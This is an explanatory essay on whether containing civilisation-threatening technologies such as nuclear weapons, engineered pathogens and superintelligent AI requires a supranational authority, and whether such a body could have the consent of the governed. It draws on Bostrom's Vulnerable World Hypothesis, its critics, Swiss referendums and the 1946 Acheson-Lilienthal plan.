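# Worldwide Containment of Dangerous Technology, Supranational Authority and the Consent of the Governed

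## What containment, supranational authority and consent mean

Some technologies can kill people far from where they are built or used. Nuclear weapons were the first to raise this fear on a world scale, and biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have since raised it again. Containment means stopping anyone, anywhere, from building, spreading or using such a technology outside agreed limits. Does containment require a body with authority over states? If so, could the people living under that body give informed consent to it?

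Swiss voters are due to decide whether their country should join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use these weapons. Campaigners forced the vote by submitting signatures in December 2025, according to Le News' *Swiss to vote on accession to UN nuclear ban treaty* (2025). Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, opposes joining. It argues in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) that joining would be purely symbolic, since no nuclear-armed state has joined, and that it could harm Swiss security. In 1962, when the authorities had been considering nuclear weapons for the army, 65.2 percent of voters rejected a constitutional ban on making, importing, storing or using them on Swiss territory, according to Bolliger's *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot* (2010).

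Even if they refused again, Switzerland would not be free to build a bomb, because it promised not to under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. That promise binds Switzerland because Switzerland made it. A holdout state is one that refuses to join a containment agreement or leaves it. Suppose a state never made such a promise, and its citizens voted freely to keep open the option of a weapon that could kill people on every continent. People elsewhere would bear the risk without having had a vote. If a world body intervened, outsiders would be overruling the citizens who voted.

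The argument over worldwide containment began with the atomic bomb. The United States tested one on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August. Atomic scientists then lobbied for international control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), and in 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". That year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the dangerous parts of the atomic industry under an international authority. Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, also asks how to control synthetic biology (making new life forms from scratch) and AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hypothesises that some inventions would devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at preventing it. Much of the fear about AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI substantially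 more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### Containment

Ordinary regulators accept some rate of failure. A road-safety agency that halves road deaths has done well. But Bess thinks it is not enough to "minimize the risk" from technologies that could end civilisation. He compares them to a shady business deal that pays a million dollars if it succeeds and gets the investor's whole family killed if it fails. The comparison explains why people who favour containment want far tighter limits than they would accept for cars or medicines. It cannot be a literal standard, because no real system of control can bring the chance of failure to zero.

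Containment also has to reach further than national regulation, which can do its job within one country. Strict rules in 190 countries may protect nobody if a laboratory in one more country releases an engineered pathogen that spreads between people. This is a weakest-link problem, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Dangerous technologies differ in how far they fit that description. One more nuclear-armed state makes the world more dangerous without making catastrophe certain, whereas a single release of a bad enough pathogen might by itself cause one.

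A government that relies on deterrence leaves the weapon in place and threatens to retaliate if it is used. In 1961 the Swiss government cited the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons in opposing a ban that voters rejected the next year. Deterrence and containment can conflict, since a state that wants to deter its enemies may want the weapon that containment would deny it. Threats of retaliation also cannot prevent a laboratory accident, and they do little to deter a group with no territory to strike.

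Containment also does not require giving up a technology. The NPT guarantees every member the civilian use of nuclear energy, under controls run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Swiss ban on new nuclear power plants, by contrast, renounces a peaceful use of the technology in one country and constrains nobody outside it. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that an alliance of parties is trying to save the ban from repeal with more than 131,800 signatures. A containment agreement can ban some uses entirely, as the 2017 treaty does for weapons, and still allow reactors and medical isotopes.

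However, inspectors have more to do when an agreement permits more of a technology in order to keep its benefits. The parties need verification, which is checking by inspection, monitoring or intelligence that everyone keeps the agreement. They also have to worry about breakout, a dash by one party to acquire the forbidden technology before others can respond. For example, a state with a large civilian enrichment plant could build a bomb faster than a state with none.

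### Authority over states

An intergovernmental body is an organisation of states whose rules bind each member only so far as that member has agreed. A supranational authority can bind states, or people and firms inside them, even when a state's government disagrees. The European Union is the usual example. *A New Form of Organisation*, a legal study of the Union, defines a "supranational union" as an organisation that carries out a wide variety of public tasks by "exercising public power in its member states". An authority over one dangerous technology could be much narrower. For example, it might overrule governments on enriched uranium but on nothing else.

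"Supranational" covers a lot of ground, and two people can agree that containment needs such an authority while picturing very different bodies. It helps to ask which of five powers a body holds:

- Inspect. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.
- Decide by majority. Ministers in the Council of the European Union pass most laws by a weighted majority, over the objections of the governments they outvote.
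- Act directly on people or property. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not states.
- Punish. The European Commission fines companies that break competition law.
- Bind states that never joined or wish to leave. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed an irrevocable league of European princes, whose members would together make war on any state that broke the treaty.

A body can hold some of these powers without the others. The IAEA can inspect, but it cannot fine or imprison anyone. If there is a serious breach, its board can at most curtail the agency's assistance and report the matter to the United Nations. The International Criminal Court can try people but has no police to arrest them. The European Union holds the first four powers in some fields, but members can leave, as Britain did. A borderline case is a UN Security Council committee that keeps blacklists of named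 individuals. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives these blacklists as an example of global rules that harm particular people. The committee acts on those people only indirectly, because national governments have to freeze their bank accounts.

A formal right to stay out can also give a state less freedom than it appears to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a state has to belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) to take part effectively in the world economy, and has to accept a large number of intrusive rules when it joins. Nobody forces it to join, but the economic disadvantage of staying out has much of the same effect as a power to bind outsiders.

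The fifth power matters most to both questions. States can agree by treaty to inspections, majority votes and even fines, and each will have consented at the start. A body can deal with a determined holdout on its own authority only if it can bind states that never agreed or have changed their minds, but such a body also has the weakest claim to anyone's consent.

A world state would be a single government with general powers and superior force over the whole world, which is far more than a supranational authority over one technology. Scholars differ on what counts as a world state. According to the political scientist Richard Falk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires at least compulsory settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some central leadership. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically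 Necessary*, requires only a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries in his world state could keep control of education, taxation and culture, and even keep their armies, provided that none used force without collective authorisation.

Wendt's thin definition makes it harder to argue that containment can stop well short of a world state. A body that licenses laboratories or counts centrifuges is nowhere near his threshold. But a body that could overpower any nuclear-armed holdout would need more force than any state has, and the right to use it, which would give it much of what Wendt means by a world state, whatever its founders called it. How much authority containment requires therefore depends a good deal on whether other states can persuade or pay the holdouts to comply, or would have to defeat them.

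### Consent and legitimacy

State consent is agreement that a government gives, usually by signing and ratifying a treaty. Popular consent comes from the people who will live under the arrangement, either directly or through representatives they can remove. Even in a well-run democracy, the government and the people can disagree. In 1986 the Swiss government proposed joining the United Nations and both houses of parliament approved, but 75.7 percent of voters refused and no canton was in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Decisively Spurn U.N. Membership*. Switzerland joined only after a second vote in 2002, which passed by 1,489,110 to 1,237,629, according to the official gazette, the Bundesblatt (2002).

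In a country without referendums, the approval of government and parliament in 1986 would have settled the matter. It would have counted as state consent, and arguably as popular consent too, since voters could remove the members of parliament who gave it. Yet three in four voters said no in the referendum. Many governments and parliaments could likewise approve a treaty creating a powerful world authority that most of their voters oppose, and most of these countries would never hold a referendum that revealed the opposition.

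Informed consent requires more than a vote. People must choose freely, after being told what they are agreeing to and what the alternatives are, and they must understand what they were told. The 1962 referendum was free, and turnout was 55.6 percent. But according to Bolliger, opponents of the ban told voters that small and "clean" atomic bombs would be possible in the foreseeable future. Nobody knows how many people believed this or voted because of it. If many did, the result expressed the voters' will but fell short of an informed choice about nuclear weapons.

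Consent matters here because many people think it gives a body legitimacy, which is the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that a body can be an effective authority, one whose orders people obey, without being a legitimate one. Buchanan and Keohane separate the normative sense of legitimacy, in which an institution has the right to rule, from the sociological sense, in which people widely believe that it does. When people argue over whether the WTO is legitimate, they disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about whether the public believes it does.

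Opinion polls can be mistaken for consent. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons paid for a survey of 1,007 people in Switzerland, and Swissinfo reported majority support for joining the 2017 treaty. The result is evidence of what people would like, but it does not authorise anything, because answering a pollster commits nobody and the respondents had no reason to weigh the matter as they might before a binding vote.

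Buchanan and Keohane divide the right to rule into two parts. The people who run an institution must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. Those under the rules must also have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on whether they like a particular rule. For example, a club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason even when one of the rules is silly. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately ask less of global institutions than philosophers usually ask of states, partly because global institutions generally do not wield coercive power. The case for this lenient standard would be weaker for an authority that could punish people and bind holdouts, since it would wield such power.

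States also have a claim against such a body. *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy* (van der Vossen, 2012) starts from the common view that a legitimate state has a right to rule its subjects and a right against outside interference in its domestic governance. A free vote to stay out of a ban looks like an exercise of both rights, but building something that could kill foreigners may not count as domestic governance.

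### Why the two questions are independent

Even if the world needs an authority to survive, that authority does not necessarily have the right to rule. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, gives the clearest reason why. He argues that justifying the state means showing that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than every feasible alternative without one. Legitimacy depends instead on the actual history of a particular state's dealings with the people it governs. He uses the example of the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which does little more than protect people. If outsiders imposed such a state entirely by force, it would have no better right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would, even if it protected everybody.

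Simmons is writing about states, but the argument also applies to supranational bodies. After a narrowly avoided nuclear war, three great powers might set up an inspectorate, give it all five powers and force every other country to submit. If nothing weaker could prevent the next war, the inspectorate would be necessary. On Simmons's account, it would still lack the right to rule the people it protected.

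A supranational authority can also have consent without being needed. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a voluntary agreement between states that greatly reduced the pollution damaging the ozone layer. If the people of every country had instead voted, freely and with a good grasp of the facts, to create a supranational ozone authority with power to fine factories anywhere, it would have had about as strong a claim to legitimacy as any institution could, but it would have been unnecessary if the Protocol was already enough.

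Simmons himself says, however, that most political philosophers of his time used the same arguments to establish both justification and legitimacy, an approach he calls Kantian. On that approach, showing that a world authority was needed and acceptably designed might largely establish its right to rule. Even then, need alone would not settle which authority had that right. Buchanan and Keohane observe that everyone may agree that some institution is necessary and still disagree, for reasons of interest or morality, about which one deserves support. A government could accept that the world needs a single authority over engineered pathogens but reject the one proposed because rival governments would control the votes.

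## The argument that some technologies must be controlled everywhere

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he does not think governments have been especially careful or wise. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

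Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He supposes that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a nuclear bomb. Szilard could hardly have contained the secret. Few colleagues would drop the subject without being told why, and telling them would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded the US government to close every physics department, the displaced students and professors would speculate about the reason. Some would guess right, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might ban glass, seize batteries, raid homes and execute people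 on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Real nuclear bombs are hard to make, but nobody planned this difficulty, and physicists learned of it only by doing the research. Few actors have nuclear weapons because fissile material is scarce, not because the energy is expensive. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000.

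### The hypothesis

Bostrom proposes that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
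- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

By devastation he means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent would now be more than 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

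Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold of harm in his definition below extinction. He wants to know when the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and he thinks someone who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The threshold therefore depends on how he weighs catastrophe against world government, and a reader who fears world government more than he does could fairly ask for a higher one.

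He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since people could in principle restrict technology, change human motives, or make policing or global governance far more effective. He thinks the first two could help only a little. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and if it succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Motives are hard to change across billions of people. That leaves policing within states and governance between them, and how much of each the world would need depends on the kind of danger.

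### What each kind of danger would require

The easy bomb belongs to what Bostrom calls Type 1, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. A weapon can qualify because it is extremely easy to make or because it is extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Punishment would not deter people who expect to die anyway, so the police would have to stop them while they were still preparing, and Bostrom sketches a scheme in which everyone wears a camera. If any government declined to police its own people in this way, governance between states would be needed too, since attackers would need only one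 safe haven.

In Type 2a the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because neither could find all the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever struck first would survive mostly unscathed, and each government would know that the other was thinking the same thing. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could have a similar structure if the leading developer had to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The remedy has to be governance between states. Domestic policing does nothing about these incentives and may make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were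 very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

Type 2b involves a great many actors who each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so that the combined emissions of drivers and factories raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. He thinks a private saving of less than 1 percent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into such an action. Preventing this requires some way to get every state to regulate, but a state can usually enforce its rules with ordinary fines after the fact, and a few polluters who evade them do little harm.

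Type 0 covers disasters that people cause by accident because nobody foresees the danger. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Some years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If that calculation had been the wrong one, human history would have ended in 1945. Bostrom reserves Type 0 for cases in which well-coordinated actors would still have gone ahead. If they proceed only because they fear that a rival will, he counts the case as Type 2a. Neither policing nor governance would directly prevent a Type 0 disaster, because the authorities would have approved the experiment. Better risk assessment might help. If the first team did stop in time, governance would matter for keeping less careful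 teams from continuing.

### The arithmetic of the weakest link

A simple calculation shows why people who take these dangers seriously want control to reach everywhere. Suppose n actors can each cause a disaster, and each independently has probability p of doing so over some period. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Capable actors (n) | Chance that each causes the disaster (p) | Chance that at least one does |
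|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 1% | 8.6% |
| 193 | 1% | 86% |
| 193 | 0.026% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 63% |

If all 193 members of the United Nations could cause the disaster, each would have to keep its own risk below about 0.027 percent, or roughly one in 3,800, to keep the total under 5 percent. If only five states could cause it, each could run a risk of about 1 percent for the same total. The last row is based on Bostrom's suggestion that more than one person in a million may belong to the group that no punishment would deter. At that rate, disaster is more likely than not once a million people have the means.

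Misjudgment can contribute to p as well as malice. Bostrom notes that even actors who share the same goals will judge the evidence differently, and that the one who judges worst may act alone. If a hundred well-meaning scientists each decide whether to publish a dangerous weapon design, a single scientist who is too optimistic can release it.

The formula assumes that the states' risks are independent, but real states influence one another. If every laboratory in the world followed the same flawed safety manual, they would tend to fail together, and the total risk would be lower than the formula suggests for the same p. If either every state causes the disaster or none does, the total for 193 states is 1 percent, the same as for one state. If the failures never coincide, the risks add up. For five states at 1 percent each, the total is therefore between 1 and 5 percent, however their risks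 are related. For 193 states, it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent.

Rivalry creates a different problem, because it makes p depend on n. One government's weapons programme frightens its neighbour into starting another. The number of pairs of states that could go to war also grows faster than the number of states, from ten pairs among five states to 18,528 among 193. Deterrence may have the opposite effect by making each state more cautious, and a formula with a fixed p cannot show which effect is stronger.

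The calculation also assumes that every actor is equally careful. Suppose instead that 192 states each have a risk of 0.01 percent and one careless state has a risk of 20 percent. The total risk is about 22 percent. Making the 192 careful states perfectly safe would only lower it to 20 percent, but if the careless state became as careful as the rest, it would fall to about 2 percent. A treaty that every responsible government signs may therefore achieve very little if the careless one stays out.

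Finally, p has to be stated for a given period of time. If five states each run a 1 percent risk of disaster every year, the probability of at least one disaster over fifty years is about 92 percent. For a single state, it is about 40 percent. Reducing the number of capable actors is likely to delay a disaster, but in the long run the ones who remain also have to become safer.

Still, n matters a great deal, and governments can sometimes change it without changing anyone's motives. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, suggests that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but one with thousands of rogue nuclear actors cannot. He worries that superintelligence would reduce the expertise and resources such projects need, and so raise n quickly for several technologies at once. Bostrom would lower n in biology by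 having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

### Is the world really becoming more vulnerable?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. Many people in the technology world were warning that guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever fewer people do ever more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper and who had plotted an index of how lethal different weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were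 only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against the claim that the trend is already visible. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a capability that nobody has yet. A chart of explosives up to 1944 would not have predicted the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen uses the story to show that technology can jump in ways that surprise even well-informed people.

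But if, as that defence implies, no past record can count against the hypothesis, it is hard to say how probable the hypothesis is. Nielsen concedes that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable even under the default condition. He took the friendly version for granted for most of his life but now doubts it. He observes that people's views on the matter depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have intuitions from seeing simple rules produce fire and chain reactions, while economists have different ones.

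In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, and no longer whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors for far less money. If he is right about 2026, this is the trend Hanson asked to see, but Nielsen offers it as a judgement without a data series, so Hanson's request remains unmet.

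The best-documented case of a group that tried is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse and then tried to start it. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. People with the motive clearly exist, which supports Bostrom, and some of them can recruit chemists. But even this large, well-funded group killed several orders of magnitude fewer people than it aimed to, which supports Hanson on capability, at least as capability stood in the 1990s.

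Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. He suspects that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For any extreme scenario that favours more governance, someone can offer one that favours less, and it may be very hard to weigh the two. Bostrom says he will discuss "almost nothing" of the potential downsides, because people already know and appreciate them. Hanson replies that someone looking for new benefits of governance should also look for new harms. This objection seems fair, though Bostrom's paper still works as a list of reasons on one side, which is roughly how he describes it.

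Many people would rather let innovation proceed and deal with problems as they come up, as governments did with the ozone hole. Nielsen thinks this is the best reply a sceptic can make. He grants that asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change went badly, but points out that for every such case, existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other innovations.

Whether the approach would work for a black ball depends on how much warning there is. Bostrom points out that governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions, and that one reluctant country can delay everything for decades. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that the nuclear danger was real, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. He adds that protection could be needed within hours or days of seeing a danger. With a slower danger,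 the sceptic may well be right. Nobody knows which kind will come next, so the disagreement is partly about whether to accept the burdens of protection against the fast kind now.

### Making defence easier

Some critics accept that the world may be vulnerable but want to change technology rather than government. Bostrom proposed part of this in 2002 as "differential technological development", slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones so that, for example, a vaccine arrives before the pathogen. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, goes further in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to build technology that favours defenders without giving central authorities more power. He thinks these two aims belong together because decentralised and democratic politics does best when defence is easy.

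Nielsen compares the problem to fire safety. Countries make the surroundings safe, with building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than trying to design matches that arsonists can't use. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this. He suggests that people could protect themselves against engineered pathogens in a similar way, by securing the buildings they live and work in. High-containment laboratory space costs, very roughly, a small multiple of what property costs in San Francisco. He proposes only that securing buildings on a large scale might become affordable if biological disasters became common or bad enough, not that everyone should live in a laboratory.

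Good defences would undercut the weakest-link argument, because countries that can protect themselves against a technology have less need for it to be controlled everywhere. For example, a country whose buildings stop airborne infection is safer even if a laboratory abroad is careless, and it can install air filters without any foreign government's permission.

But defence is expensive and slow. A fire is much easier to start than to guard against, and Nielsen expects technology to produce new threats faster than institutions can protect society from them. Companies will not supply enough protection on their own. Airlines have cut deaths per passenger by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, because a crash immediately loses them customers and money. But markets do badly when the harm falls on third parties or takes decades to show, as with asbestos. In his 2023 notes Nielsen considers taxing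 companies for the harm their AI systems do to others, which a government would have to enforce. Poor countries might be unable to pay for filters, and if only rich countries had them, a pathogen could still kill more than 15 percent of humanity.

Bostrom answers that differential development gains time but cannot solve the problem where attack permanently keeps its advantage, as may be the case with nuclear weapons. Buterin comes close to agreeing. He thinks that where defence is hard, the more likely outcome is a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore largely about how many technologies can be defended against, which is a question for engineers and biologists as much as for political theorists. Even so, Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin would consider cutting the world's computing capacity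 by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if a dangerous AI system were emerging.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a random draw from an urn, when engineers build each technology out of neighbouring ones. Ćirković thinks researchers could map the space of possible technologies, mark the dangerous branches in advance and leave them alone, much as a good mechanic can tell which group of parts in a car is likely to fail without understanding every part.

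A rough map would be useful because it would let governments watch a few kinds of laboratory instead of everybody. Ćirković expects critics to call the task impossible, and he responds by listing experts who wrongly called things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said this of flying from New York to Paris. The list shows that experts can be wrong, but it gives little reason to think that this map can be drawn. Ćirković also doesn't address the risk that a map of black balls would help anyone who wanted one. Bostrom warns that assessing risks can add to them by producing dangerous information.

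Ćirković also proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of the people in the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. If he is right, heavy surveillance could add to the number of people it is meant to catch. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is mainly the novel and general studies of totalitarianism, and he gives no count of actual attackers.

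Having fewer such people would help, though probably less than one would think. Halving p from 1 to 0.5 percent across 193 states lowers the total risk from 86 to 62 percent. Bostrom gets an even smaller effect for individuals. Nobody knows whether it would take one destroyer or many thousands to devastate civilisation, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers then makes a difference only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A halving spans about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by 10 percent if the uncertainty covers three orders and by 5 percent if it covers six, which are the figures Bostrom suggests.

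### From worldwide control to an authority over states

Even if a technology must be controlled everywhere, the world needs a supranational body only if nothing else could get every capable actor to comply. Bostrom uses "global governance" to mean an ability to solve the gravest problems between states, and he leaves open who would have it.

Researchers sometimes abandon dangerous work voluntarily. Biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones and which immune systems might not recognise. Nielsen reports that many of those scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. No authority over states was involved. But few people could do the work at the time, and the researchers had little to gain by continuing once they understood the danger. Voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as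 more people become able to do the work, and it is least reliable where continuing promises money or military advantage.

States can also cooperate without a higher authority. Bostrom observes that the possibility of a safe first strike would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He also counts the ozone treaty as a success. If only five states can build a weapon and all five want to get rid of it, an ordinary treaty with good verification might be enough, and each state would have consented to it.

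The case for authority over states is strongest where a single state's refusal would be fatal and states are tempted to refuse. Bostrom wants robust cooperation even where states have "very strong incentives to defect from agreements or refuse to sign on". Securing this would require a body with the power to bind states that never joined or wish to leave. For the scenario he calls the safe first strike, he suggests dismantling all nuclear weapons under inspections as intrusive as necessary. Alternatively, the governing institution could keep its own arsenal to stop any attempt to rearm. An institution that held the world's only nuclear weapons would be close to Wendt's world state.

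Even then, Bostrom writes, one superpower could in theory take the place of a common authority, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He notes that this might be faster than negotiation, and that if one state had that much power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist.

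The argument therefore gives much better support to a weaker conclusion, that in the hardest cases somebody needs power over states that refuse. It does not establish that containment needs a supranational body. A dominant state would have more power over those states than most treaty organisations, and could inspect, punish and bind outsiders without winning a vote first. But other countries' citizens would have no representatives in its government and no way to remove it. People who prefer a superpower because they dislike the idea of a world authority would still be accepting most of that authority, without the votes a supranational body could offer.

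Getting there would also be dangerous. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A state that wanted to keep such a lead permanently would have to prevent every rival from catching up, and its rivals would have strong reasons to act before it succeeded, which is the same incentive to strike early that makes Type 2a dangerous. Nielsen argues that unless a single organisation with a controllable superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own and some of them will come into conflict. He does not recommend such dominance. According to Bitcoinist, Buterin wants any pause in computing to come from cooperation, and does not trust one major power to dominate the rest.

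Dominance reduces the number of actors, n, to one, but that actor still has its own annual probability of causing a disaster, p. If p is 1 percent, the chance of disaster over fifty years is about 40 percent, as before. A world authority that held the only copy of a dangerous technology would pose the same risk, unless it destroyed the technology or was much more careful than the states it replaced.

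The capacity Bostrom describes is narrower than critics sometimes suppose. It covers only coordination failures that would devastate civilisation, and need not make states cooperate on anything else. He suggests that governments might start with modest steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of materials, though he warns that these protect against only some of the dangers. He says the hypothesis does not require stabilising the world by "fully legitimate means", so a conqueror could satisfy it, though on Simmons's account the conqueror would not gain the right to rule.

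Bostrom calls the hypothesis a reason in favour of building the capacity, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that it is true, but leaves open whether building it would be desirable all things considered. Someone who thinks the hypothesis 10 percent likely has about a tenth as strong a reason as someone who is certain of it. The dangers of a powerful authority do not shrink in the same proportion, because people would have to live under it even if no civilization-destroying technology were waiting to be discovered.

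## Why the 1946 plan for atomic energy put an authority above states

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to keep atomic energy to peaceful uses. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee to prepare the American position, which gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an international body own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.

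The consultants at first expected only to list some options with their strengths and weaknesses. They came to propose international ownership after rejecting weaker arrangements one at a time, so their reasoning is a good test of whether containment needs an authority over states.

### Why the consultants rejected a ban and inspections

The 1946 plan started from three claims that the American, British and Canadian leaders had made in November 1945: atomic weapons were destructive on a new scale, no adequate defence against them existed, and no country could keep a monopoly on them. The plan's consultants called the third claim the most controversial, because many Americans believed that no other country had the industry to build a bomb. The consultants accepted it because scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics. If all three claims were true, neither secrecy nor defence would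 protect anyone for long.

A country that wants atomic power and a country that wants a bomb do many of the same things. Both mine uranium, and both may enrich it or use it in a reactor that produces plutonium. The simplest remedy, a treaty banning the bomb, would have let governments run such plants as long as they promised not to make weapons. Their neighbours would have had only that promise to rely on, so a state that feared a surprise attack would have had a reason to start a secret weapons programme of its own.

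Many people therefore wanted to add international inspectors. The consultants studied this option and agreed unanimously that inspection could not work as the only safeguard. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new ways of cheating.

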